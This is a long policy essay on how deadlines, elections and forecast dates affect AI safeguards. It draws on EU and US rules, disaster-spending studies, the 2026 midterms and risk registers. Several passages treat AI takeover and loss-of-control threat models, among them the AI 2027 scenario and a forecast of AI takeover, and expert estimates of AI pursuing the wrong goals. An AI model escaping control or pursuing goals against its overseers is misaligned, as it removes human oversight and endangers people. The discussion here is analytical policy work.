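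By 5 December 2026, governments had reached no such agreement, and with less than four weeks left they will almost certainly not reach one in time. The closest equivalents are the Norwegian and Finnish call to control frontier models and the Paris Call, both of which are statements of intent. Guterres's request at Bridgetown for a framework within a year effectively moves the campaign's date to November 2027. It is also less demanding, since a framework for managing risks need not prohibit anything.

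The result is best classed as lapsing. The campaigners may have contributed to the autumn's statements, but nobody has shown this, and more capable models seem a likelier cause. A few red lines do exist. The EU's bans are binding in 27 countries. In November 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though they had no target year to meet. Their statement was a single sentence with no means of verification, so its value is limited.

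### Documents and limits

| Safeguard | Kind of task | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US order: management and hiring tasks | Procedures and documents | Met, some late |
| US order: reporting by developers | Regular reports | Met on paper, then lapsed |
| EU: banned practices | Limits on behaviour | Met in law; in many countries, perhaps only on paper |
| EU: general-purpose models | Mostly documents | Met |
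| EU: high-risk uses | Limits, tests and documents | Postponed by 12 to 16 months |
| Autonomous weapons treaty | Limits on behaviour | Postponed by at least two years, legal force undecided |
| International red lines | Limits on behaviour | Lapsing |

Officials and companies finished documents and procedures more often than governments agreed on limits. Under the Seoul commitments, most of the companies published something by the deadline, but few said much about controlling their models. In Geneva, governments kept the drafting process but deleted the limits from its description.

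The two exceptions suggest a different explanation. The EU's bans took effect on schedule although they are limits, while US developers' reporting, a procedure, lapsed. The EU's legislature had already voted for the bans, so nobody needed to agree to anything more when the date came. The weapons treaty and the red lines needed new agreement from governments that did not want to be bound, and the high-risk duties needed standards, guidance and 27 sets of authorities. Deadlines seem to work fairly well when whoever sets them can also order the work, and the work does not depend on many others. Writing a document often meets these conditions, which may be why documents so often get finished.

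Finishing a document can still be valuable. A company that has written a framework has at least made a promise that outsiders can quote back to it, and a council of AI officers may later do useful work that nobody planned. The danger is that officials treat the document itself as the safeguard. GAO gave agencies 13 full marks for doing what the order required, but it did not try to assess whether any federal AI system became safer.

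### How much four cases can show

These four cases cannot establish a general rule. All are prominent, and prominent deadlines may attract more effort or more opposition than obscure ones. Two are legal instruments and two are appeals by people with no power to enforce them, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the kind of task from that of the authority behind it. The number of successes also depends on how finely the cases are divided. Counting each of the order's 150 requirements separately would make the overall record look excellent.

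This evidence lacks a comparison with safeguards that had no deadline. Stanford's tracker would allow a rough one, because it labels each requirement as time-limited, open-ended or ongoing. If agencies completed open-ended tasks nearly as often as time-limited tasks of similar difficulty, the deadlines did little. By day 90, agencies had started on at least 17 requirements that had a later deadline or none, which hints that they were not working only to deadlines. But the order lasted less than 15 months and came from a president who cared about it, so agencies may have made more progress on tasks without deadlines than they would in an ordinary programme.

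The EU's timetable contradicts the strong claim that deadlines reliably push severe risks aside in favour of harms that are easier to count, since the rules covering loss of control started on time and those covering hiring did not. It is consistent with a weaker claim, that the parts of a severe risk addressed by a deadline are the parts someone can write down.

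## Do elections decide which AI harms politicians address?

Politicians who misjudge voters can lose their jobs, so election days probably influence them more than most other dates. If voters reward results they can see, politicians have a reason to deal with harms people already notice and put off prevention. Researchers have tested this with natural disasters, where a government can spend money protecting people before a flood or helping them afterward.

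### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the vote in US counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control, and added up each county's spending over the three years before each election. They tracked changes within each county over time and controlled for national swings, disaster damage and the previous vote for the president's party.

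Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person won the president's party about 0.77 percentage points more of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect, with estimates close to zero.

Preparedness was nonetheless a good investment. A 1% increase over two election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle and preparedness cost $670 million over two, so the saving per dollar was

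(0.01 × 0.105 × $47 billion) / (0.01 × $670 million) ≈ $7.37

A levee also protects people in later election cycles. With those savings included, Healy and Malhotra estimate a total of about $15 saved per dollar spent, assuming that the protection loses 6% of its value a year and that money earns 4%. Their standard error implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average, and the next project would probably save less than those the government had already chosen. But even $3 per dollar is a good return, and from 1985 to 2004 the government spent nearly 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness.

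Healy and Malhotra got similar estimates when they counted only spending in the last year before an election, so voters did not forget earlier relief. They called voters myopic because voters did not reward protection before a disaster, however close the election was. Elections may therefore give politicians a steady reason to neglect prevention, one that does not get stronger as election day approaches.

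Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, not collective relief such as money for clearing debris. If people judge AI policy the same way, a government would gain more votes by compensating victims of voice-cloning fraud than by preventing the fraud. This would weaken the incentive to prevent both near-term harms and catastrophes, though a catastrophe would leave fewer opportunities to make up for the damage afterward.

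Voters might reward prevention more if they understood it better. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study in which people opposed preparedness spending mainly because they lacked information or had misconceptions about its advantages over disaster relief. A lack of personal experience with disasters did not explain their opposition.

### Do governments spend more before elections?

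Economists use the term "political budget cycle" for governments raising spending or cutting taxes before an election. *Seeing the forest through the trees* (Philips, 2016) combined 1,198 estimates from 88 studies published between 2000 and 2015. Governments spent more, collected less revenue and borrowed more around elections, but the effects were small. The average correlation with elections was about 0.05 for spending and, in absolute value, 0.11 for the budget balance. A correlation of 0.11 means that elections account for only about 1% of the variation that other factors leave unexplained.

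Philips found signs that journals favour studies with positive results, but the effect remained after a correction for this. A second meta-analysis, *Political Budget Cycles*, covered 58 studies and concluded that leaders manipulate budgets to get re-elected, but that researchers have exaggerated how much they do so.

Philips found the strongest effect in grants from one level of government to another, and no consistent effect for education and health, construction, or wages and subsidies. This does not clearly support the theory's prediction that visible spending rises the most. Rich and developing economies looked about equally susceptible to these cycles in Philips's analysis, although researchers have generally thought the cycles are larger in countries that are less developed, less democratic and less open about their budgets.

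Afonso, Alves and Leal (2026), in *Exploring Political Budget Cycles in the EU-27*, used quarterly figures from 2000 to 2024, which show the timing better than annual ones. In the year before an election, government spending excluding interest rose by about 0.49% of GDP, while revenue did not change noticeably. Some of the increase went to public investment, and it began before the final year. So a government trying to win votes may still build things that last, although the effect on investment disappeared when they measured changes from one quarter to the next.

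Afonso and colleagues found these increases before regular elections but not before early ones. This suggests that knowing the date years in advance gives a government time to plan its spending, much as a routine policy window gives advocates time to prepare a proposal. But early elections often follow a political crisis, which could also hold spending down. Philips also found slightly smaller effects on spending in studies of elections with fixed dates. I think the effect of a predictable date is plausible but unsettled.

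### When elected governments invest anyway

Elected governments sometimes pay for protection well in advance. In February 1997, Canada's federal government and most of its provinces agreed to raise pension contributions from under 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% by 2003, mainly to build up a fund for people who would retire decades later. The federal government won re-election that June. The political scientist Alan Jacobs compared pension reforms in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States in *Governing for the Long Term* (2011). He argues that politicians make such investments when they feel fairly safe electorally, expect the policy to work, and have institutions that stop organised groups from shifting the cost onto others.

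A disaster elsewhere can also make voters willing to pay for prevention. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California's voters approved Proposition 1E, which let the state borrow $4.1 billion for flood control. Most of the money was for the Central Valley, yet 67% of voters in Los Angeles County supported the measure. Experts had warned about the levees before Katrina, but Healy and Malhotra note that large-scale action came only afterward.

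The concern faded quickly, even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there ranked flood protection as the top concern. The two questions differed, but the drop is large enough to fit Downs's account of attention that rises and fades. By then, California's voters had already committed the money, so the work there did not depend on continued public concern.

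### Election deepfakes in 2024

Countries with about half the world's population held national elections in 2024, and many officials feared that fake audio and video of candidates would mislead voters. In January, a robocall using a clone of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. Less than three weeks later, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on robocalls covered AI-generated voices.

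Twenty companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, announced an accord at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February. Their eight commitments included developing ways to mark AI-made content, looking for deceptive election content on their platforms, and being open about their policies. The accord had no penalties or numerical targets, and its title limited it to the 2024 elections.

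State legislators moved quickly too. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, counted five states with laws on election deepfakes at the start of 2024 and about 20 by the end of the year. California's legislators wrote one of their laws to take effect immediately, before the November vote. A federal judge blocked most of it on free speech grounds about two weeks after the governor signed it.

The damage was smaller than many people had feared. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, identified 27 pieces of viral AI-made content across the British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no clear evidence that the content had affected the results. Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan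 of Princeton University examined 78 uses of AI in elections and judged that half were not deceptive. They argued that in most of the other cases, people could have made something similar cheaply without AI.

The companies' precautions may have helped, but there was no comparable election without them to compare against. If the precautions were the main reason for the low numbers, people who wanted to deceive voters should have needed AI and been unable to use it. Kapoor and Narayanan's finding suggests that they mostly did not need it. The studies also leave out undetected fakes, and private messages are hard to search.

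The 2024 elections clearly drew politicians' attention to election deepfakes, but it is harder to show that another AI harm got less attention as a result. Eight of the 20 companies that signed the Munich accord also signed the safety commitments at Seoul three months later. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on election deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. A year later, with no general election due, he signed a milder law on frontier models.

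That sequence fits the claim that elections favour visible harms, but Newsom was not on the ballot in 2024. Industry lobbying explains it better, since AI companies had lobbied hard against SB 1047 and the later law dropped the provisions they disliked most. The 2024 election probably affected AI safeguards most by making Trump president, since he then revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

### What candidates talked about in 2026

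By the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, AI had become a much larger campaign issue. The clearest evidence comes from local votes on data centers. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict their construction (quoted in Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Voters sided against data centers in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026).

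Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that voters mostly worried about water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on local grids. Data centers also bring jobs and tax revenue, but in these places those benefits evidently did not outweigh the concerns. In a Bowling Green State University poll taken the month before, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centers.

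Candidates responded to this mood by campaigning against data centers. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising a moratorium on data centers until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers".

*The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, reports that candidates or their allies used messages about holding those companies to account in 136 races for Congress or governor, including 100 of the 435 House races. Democratic campaigns did so more than four times as often as Republican ones, and most commonly linked the companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington.

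Tech Oversight contrasts this with only two such ads by Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024, but the comparison is shaky because it sets a count of races against a count of ads, and the searches Tech Oversight describes go back only to July 2026. The search terms included "data center", "big tech" and "kids online", but not "superintelligence", "extinction" or "jobs". An ad about losing control of AI would have counted only if it also used one of the listed terms or something similar. The report is therefore decent evidence that data centers featured widely, but poor evidence of how often candidates discussed severe risks.

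| AI issue | Attention in the 2026 campaign | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 40 of 41 local votes against them; a common theme in ads; a moratorium pledge in Texas | An advocacy group counted the ads |
| Jobs | Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed tied AI to jobs and affordability | Rests mainly on one candidate |
| Children's safety | Some ads, though fewer than on living costs or corruption | No count of its own |
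| Catastrophic risk | El-Sayed's proposed ban on superintelligence; some ads warning of AI's dangers; AI safety in a New York primary | The ad search was not designed to find it |

El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the election and wanted a cabinet-level agency to regulate it, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). El-Sayed's campaign raised superintelligence and jobs together, but few other candidates seem to have gone that far.

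Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national set of rules, while Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Curi reports that they had spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, with ads that largely avoided AI. Their strategists presumably thought other subjects would win more votes.

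The AI super PACs' biggest fight was over a politician who had worked on catastrophic risk. Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in June. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Together they spent nearly 30% of the $79 million that AI super PACs put into House and Senate races in the whole cycle. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected the subject. The spending against Bores may still make other legislators wary of writing such laws.

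In an NBC News exit poll cited by Stanciuc, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, and 56% said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the second question combined AI with data centers, the answers can't separate voters worried about their electricity bills from those worried about superintelligence. Voters may also call several issues "major". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says that anger over data centers helped Democrats win control of Congress, which seems likely in some close races. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterms anyway.

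### Would data centers have become an issue anyway?

People who live near a data center hear its cooling fans and share its electricity grid whether or not an election is coming. Construction had also grown enormously since 2024, which could explain the rise in attention by itself. Some residents also acted before November. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) lists six local votes earlier in 2026 and three still to come, along with recall elections against officials.

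Even so, 41 of those 50 votes took place on one day, partly because it is cheaper to add a question to a ballot that people are already filling in. The schedule can still matter, because a campaign that needs signatures against a data center by the summer has a reason to organise in the spring.

Governor Abbott's order to halt data center permits in Texas is the best sign that an election changed what an official did. Abbott gave the order to the state's environmental regulator on 21 September, six weeks before the vote, after the opposing campaign had blamed Abbott for the rapid spread of data centers. Public anger might have forced the same decision in a year without an election, but probably not so soon.

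It is much less clear that data centers drew attention away from severe risks. During the same campaign, more people called for slowing frontier AI development, including some heads of AI companies, and governments held their autumn safety meetings within weeks of the vote. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, about seven months before the state's election for governor. Attention to AI as a whole was growing, so both subjects could get more of it at once.

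The two causes may even help each other. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned US capacity. Developers need that capacity to train and run frontier models, so a vote about noise and water could slow them down. But restricting data centers is a crude way to reduce catastrophic risk, because companies can build in other states or countries, and a local ban doesn't make models safer. Politicians who stop a building project might also feel that they have dealt with AI.

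### Comparisons that could isolate the election

AI changes so much in a year that any difference between 2026 and 2025 or 2027 could have causes other than the election. For example, by Public Citizen's count, about 15 states passed laws on election deepfakes in 2024, an election year, compared with three in 2023 and about eight in 2025. But the tools for making fakes also improved over that period, and legislators copied each other's bills.

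States with different election calendars offer a better comparison. Most states elected a governor in November 2026, but Virginia and New Jersey had done so a year earlier. Researchers could compare states with similar amounts of data center construction and check whether governors who faced voters in 2026 were more likely to restrict data centers that autumn than governors who did not. They would need to look separately at governors who could not run again, because those governors have less reason to please voters.

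The US Senate may be the best place to test whether elections favour visible harms. Only about a third of its seats come up every two years, on a schedule that long predates AI. The two senators from a state represent the same voters and have the same data centers in their state, but they normally face election in different years. If elections do favour visible harms, the senator facing voters in 2026 should have spent a larger share of their AI speeches, bills and hearing questions on data centers than the other senator did, and a smaller share on catastrophic risk, with the gap widening as November approached. The two may belong to different parties or sit on different committees, so researchers would have to average over many states and include the years before the campaign.

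## Does giving a long-term risk a date get it more attention?

Elections and legal deadlines set dates by which politicians need results. Forecasts give another kind of date, the year when a danger might arrive, and people worried about severe AI risks have published several such forecasts. They hope that officials who would ignore a danger with no date will take up one that could arrive in three years. Whether this works depends partly on how far ahead officials look, because the same danger can rank near the bottom of a list of risks for the next two years and near the top of a list for the next ten.

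### How AI ranks over two years and over ten

The World Economic Forum, which runs the yearly Davos meeting of business and political leaders, surveyed more than 1,300 experts and leaders about 33 global risks in August and September 2025 for its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over the next two years and 5th over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two rankings, but it ranked 8th for 2026 alone.

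| Risk | 2026 | Next two years | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8th | 30th | 5th |
| Geoeconomic confrontation, such as sanctions | 1st | 1st | 19th |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th | 2nd | 4th |
| Extreme weather | 3rd | 4th | 1st |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 13th | 24th | 3rd |

In the World Economic Forum's results, AI looks like a fairly serious threat this year, a minor one until 2028 and a grave one by 2036. The 2026 result is out of line because it comes from a different question. For that year, the Forum asked each person to pick the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis. About 4% chose AI, or roughly 50 people, and about 3% chose the risk in 10th place, a difference of only a dozen or so people. For the longer periods, people rated the severity of every risk from 1 to 7, and the Forum averaged the ratings. A risk that greatly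 worries a small group but not everyone else can rank high on the first question and low on the second.

The two-year and ten-year ranks are easier to compare, since the Forum asked the same people the same question about both. But a rank doesn't show how far apart the average scores are, and if many risks have similar scores, a small change in one risk's score can move it many places. The Forum suggests that AI may rank low over two years because people see its dangers as still fairly distant, or because they see them as part of other risks, such as disinformation and armed conflict. If the second explanation is right, disinformation's high rank partly reflects concern about AI.

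The survey also measures the perceptions of people in many fields. Saadia Zahidi (2026), a Forum managing director, writes in the preface that the report does not offer predictions. The survey closed in September 2025, before the AI advances of 2026, and AI might rank higher among two-year risks if the Forum repeated the survey now.

### The same danger over different horizons

People can disagree about which of two risks is more likely because they are considering different time periods. Suppose one harm is impossible for the next two years and has a 5% chance of happening in each year after that. Its probability is zero over two years and about 34% over ten (1 − 0.95⁸). A second harm has a 3% chance of happening every year, so its probability is about 6% over two years and 26% over ten. The second harm is therefore more likely over two years but less likely over ten.

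| Horizon | Delayed harm | Steady harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0% | 6% |
| 5 years | 14% | 14% |
| 10 years | 34% | 26% |
| 20 years | 60% | 46% |

An official ranking risks over the next two years could put a steady harm first, while one ranking the same risks over ten years could put a delayed harm first, even if they agree on how much harm each risk will cause in each year.

The short list also gives late warning. If officials revise it annually, the delayed harm first appears on next year's list, one year before the danger begins. If protection takes five years to build, officials who wait for the list will finish it four years after the danger begins.

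The zero in the table is right only if there is certainly no danger in the first two years, and nobody can be certain of that about AI. If there is a 10% chance that the 5% yearly danger has already begun, the two-year probability is about 1%. Many lists would leave out a harm with a probability that low, but it would justify a lot of work on an event that could kill millions of people.

### The UK's official horizons

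The UK government's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment that emergency planners use. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, each risk's likelihood score is based on the chance that a reasonable worst-case scenario happens at least once within a set period, which is the same quantity as in the table above. Over ten years, the delayed harm would get the highest likelihood score, which starts at 25%. Over five years it would get a lower score, and over two years it would drop out entirely.

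In October 2025 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the register covers emergencies likely to occur within two to five years (Parallel Parliament, *Climate Change*, 2025). A House of Lords committee had already concluded in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that the official assessment failed to account for long-term risks and was biased against unlikely events with severe effects. The committee wanted longer horizons. In January 2023 a minister said the government had accepted nearly all of its recommendations in whole or in part (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023).

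Later that year, the Cabinet Office (2023) said it would now assess non-malicious risks, such as floods and disease, over five years. It said the Lords inquiry had informed the review behind the change. But officials had already used five years for diseases in the 2017 register, so the change may have partly restored an earlier practice.

The 2023 register also left out "chronic" risks, which build up over time rather than arriving as a single emergency. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them in a separate document. In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis answered that the 2025 register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and pointed to the new analysis and to an AI risk register kept by the science and technology department (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*,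 2026).

A separate list at least gives long-term risks a place to be recorded. But the chronic label suits a gradual loss of control much better than a sudden one. If an AI system escaped its developer's control next year, that would be a discrete event needing an emergency response, which is the kind of risk Jarvis said belongs in the main register.

A longer time horizon would not have prevented the UK from underestimating how many people a disease like Covid-19 could kill. In 2017, officials scored new infectious diseases four out of five for likelihood over the next five years, the same as pandemic flu. But in the worst case, they expected up to 100 deaths from a new disease such as a coronavirus, compared with up to 750,000 from flu. Covid-19 killed more than a thousand times as many people in the UK as they had estimated.

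Officials also did not fully act on a warning from 2016, when the government ran Exercise Cygnus, a simulated flu pandemic, and concluded that its plans could not cope with a severe one. Karen Reddin, a disaster management lecturer who took part, told the House of Lords committee that there was a "lack of will" to implement the lessons because of the EU referendum and Brexit. This is one participant's judgement, but the situation she describes closely resembles that of the twelve-item office, where work with a political date displaced preparation without one.

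The longer horizon has not solved the problem. The House of Lords' *Are we ready?* (2026), published in November by a newer committee, still found the country underprepared. Its main criticisms include that plans deal with one emergency at a time and pay too little attention to prevention.

### Forecasts that put AI on the calendar

Officials look only at the years within their government's planning horizon, so forecasters can try to get a risk considered by arguing that it will arrive within that time.

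The best-known attempt to put a date on a long-term AI risk is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI systems at a leading American company take over the coding and then the research during 2027, and soon become far more capable than people. In one ending, the company and the government keep racing against China, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, they slow down and keep the systems under control.

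In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Two months later the White House published an AI action plan called *Winning the Race*. The plan told officials to test frontier models for national security risks, but it was mostly about building AI faster, and it would probably have looked much the same if Vance had never read the scenario. A near date can also be an argument for speed, because someone who believes that extremely capable AI is two years away may want to slow everybody down or may want to get there first.

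The scenario's authors did not think 2027 was certain. They considered it roughly the most likely single year, and their median estimates (the dates by which they thought the odds were even) were somewhat later. In November 2025, Kokotajlo said that progress was running slower than the scenario and gave a new estimate of "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". In 2026 the group moved its estimates earlier again. Good forecasters revise their estimates, but the year in the title is fixed, so people who remember only the title will judge the authors by what has happened by the end of 2027.

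In November 2026, Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the practice of training AI on human feedback, had told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His forecast is about a disaster, whereas the *AI 2027* group's dates are mainly about when AI will reach certain abilities.

Others expect a longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. An official who hears only "2040" might leave the subject to a successor. But Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029, little more than two years away. The two researchers seem to disagree less about the next few years than their headline dates suggest, though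 they were describing different events.

### What 272 experts expected by 2030

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked a much larger group about one fixed period, the next five years. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity over that period. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

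If companies and governments added no new precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. They also estimated the chances if companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks:

| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
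| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year horizon because it was short enough for experts to draw on visible trends and long enough for AI to change substantially. Several risks near the top of their ranking have no agreed indicator, so a five-year horizon does not necessarily hide hard-to-measure risks if respondents think they could arrive soon. In a World Economic Forum survey at about the same time, respondents ranked AI 30th over a two-year horizon. But they answered a different question and were mostly not AI specialists, so comparing the surveys cannot show how much the horizon mattered.

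The percentages are probably too high to take literally. Saeri and colleagues note that their participants were specialists in AI risk who had no track record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. Domain experts also tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for far worse events, which would kill about 800 million people or more.

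The definition of catastrophe also covers very different outcomes. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion would seriously damage the world economy, but few people would consider it as bad as a million deaths, and the researchers acknowledge that some experts may have thought mainly about money. The 24 percentages can't be added up, because one disaster could count in several categories.

Findings also depend on which experts are asked. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, questioned 29 European policymakers, researchers and other specialists in mid-2024. Several said they were more concerned about near- and mid-term harms to society than about long-term existential risk. The panel was small, and opinion may have changed since then.

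### The objection from climate policy

Climate campaigners put a date on a long-term danger before AI researchers did, and some climate scholars think this was a mistake. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how a broad aim became a deadline. In 1992, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. They later turned this aim into a limit on warming, first 2°C and then 1.5°C as well. Scientists worked out roughly how much carbon dioxide people could still emit before reaching each limit, and then how many years that would take at the current rate.

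In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, reported that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, 12 to 34 years later, if it continued at the current rate. Newspapers took the early end of the range and announced that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe.

Asayama and colleagues argue that the date was falsely precise. It reduced a range to a single point and made that point look like the edge of a cliff, while most effects of warming are likely to be slow, gradual or intermittent. They also expect a loss of credibility if the date passes without a disaster. Finally, they worry that people who believe time has run out may accept drastic measures, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to gain time, or more authoritarian government.

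Asayama and colleagues add that a tight deadline narrows attention, and they expect governments to favour policies that meet the numerical target over policies that are fair or sustainable. Psychologists have found that people who are short of time concentrate on the pressing task and neglect others. The concern about deadlines is close to the claim about crowding out, except that here the severe risk is the one with a date.

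In 2017, Christiana Figueres, the UN's former climate chief, and six other prominent figures wrote in *Nature* that the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become almost unattainable unless emissions began to fall by 2020. They listed milestones for the world to reach by then in six areas. The environmental law scholar Jesse Reynolds reviewed the results in *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (Legal Planet, 2020). Reynolds found that emissions were falling in 2020 only because of the pandemic, and that the world was not on track for any of the milestones. Electric cars, for example, were supposed to reach 15% of new sales but stood at 2.6% in 2019. Reynolds thinks such failures discourage supporters and give opponents an easy line of attack.

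Neither article measures how much trust climate scientists lost. Both describe a plausible danger and give examples of the rhetoric, but showing damage would require evidence that people who heard a deadline trusted scientists less after it passed.

### Replies, and how well they carry over to AI

The strongest reply is that the 12-year deadline got attention. Asayama and colleagues accept that it helped prompt the school strikes, and the UK Parliament declared a climate emergency in May 2019. A month later the UK passed a 2050 net-zero emissions target into law. But ministers had asked for official advice on such a target in October 2018, just after the IPCC report and before the British protests grew large. So the report may have mattered more than the 12-year slogan newspapers made from it.

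The choice of 2030 had some scientific basis. The IPCC had found that limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot meant cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% between 2010 and 2030. The early end of its range for reaching 1.5°C now looks about right, since 2024 was the first calendar year above that level and many scientists expect the long-term average to pass it around 2030. A milestone can also be useful if the world reaches it late, as happened when electric cars passed 15% of new sales in 2023.

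It was harder to keep attention than to get it. Two environmental risks fell in the two-year ranking of the Forum's latest survey, even though 2030 was getting closer. Critical change to Earth systems dropped seven places and biodiversity loss dropped five, but both are still in the top three over ten years.

False precision is a bigger problem for AI than for the climate. Climate scientists can work from a nearly linear relationship between total carbon dioxide emissions and peak temperature. AI researchers can extrapolate the length of tasks AI systems complete, but nobody knows what task length, if any, would make loss of control likely.

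The complaint that deadlines wrongly suggest a cliff edge may apply less well to AI than to climate change. Warming does its damage gradually, whereas some AI disasters, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, could happen within days. Others, such as a slow concentration of power, would have no obvious starting date.

Lower emissions slow the climate countdown, and slower AI development would delay dangerous capabilities. A forecast based on current policy may therefore turn out wrong because people acted on it. Programmers spent years fixing software that would have misread the year 2000, and when few failures occurred on 1 January, some people concluded that the warnings had been a hoax.

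The worry about drastic measures applies strongly to AI. A government that expects a takeover within three years might seize control of AI companies, or rush its own systems into military use before a rival does. It might also negotiate limits it would otherwise have put off. Its response to a short date probably depends on what it already wanted, as Vance's reply suggests. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give some reassurance that such warnings don't narrow the public's attention, but the experiments did not include officials planning around a forecast.

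### How much should a passed date cost a forecaster?

The loss of credibility ought to depend on how confident the forecaster was. Suppose an official trusts two advisers equally. One says there is a 20% chance of an AI disaster within three years, and the other says 1%. If three years pass without one, that outcome was 80% likely according to the first adviser and 99% likely according to the second. The official's confidence in the first adviser should fall from 50% to

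0.80 / (0.80 + 0.99) ≈ 45%

So the uneventful years are only weak evidence against the more worried adviser. If that adviser had said 90%, the same calculation would put the chance that they were right at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.99), or about 9%, and the official would be right to stop listening.

Christiano's phrase "high risk" could mean 10% or 60%. If there is no takeover by November 2029, critics will probably call the warning a failed prediction, and supporters will say it was only a probability. A number would have let readers judge who was right, though most people do not update their opinions carefully, and a newspaper may drop the number anyway.

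### When a forecast date helps

A forecast is most useful to officials when they compare it with the time they need to prepare. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for high-risk systems will begin in December 2027, nearly seven years later. For a government that expects to need that long, the chance that the danger arrives within seven years matters more than the median date. An estimate with a median of 2030 puts more than half the probability within that period, and even Erdil, whose median is 2040, gives a one-in-five chance of extremely capable AI within the first two or three years. Both estimates are good reasons to start slow work such as drafting laws, training inspectors and agreeing on tests.

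The disagreement over dates matters more for measures that governments can take quickly but that are expensive to maintain, such as halting large training runs. If extremely capable AI would otherwise arrive in 2028, a halt now might be worth almost any sacrifice. If it is due in 2040, a halt now could mean giving up a decade of medical and economic benefits for little extra safety. A date helps much less with this decision, because the right choice depends on the arrival year and forecasters disagree about it.

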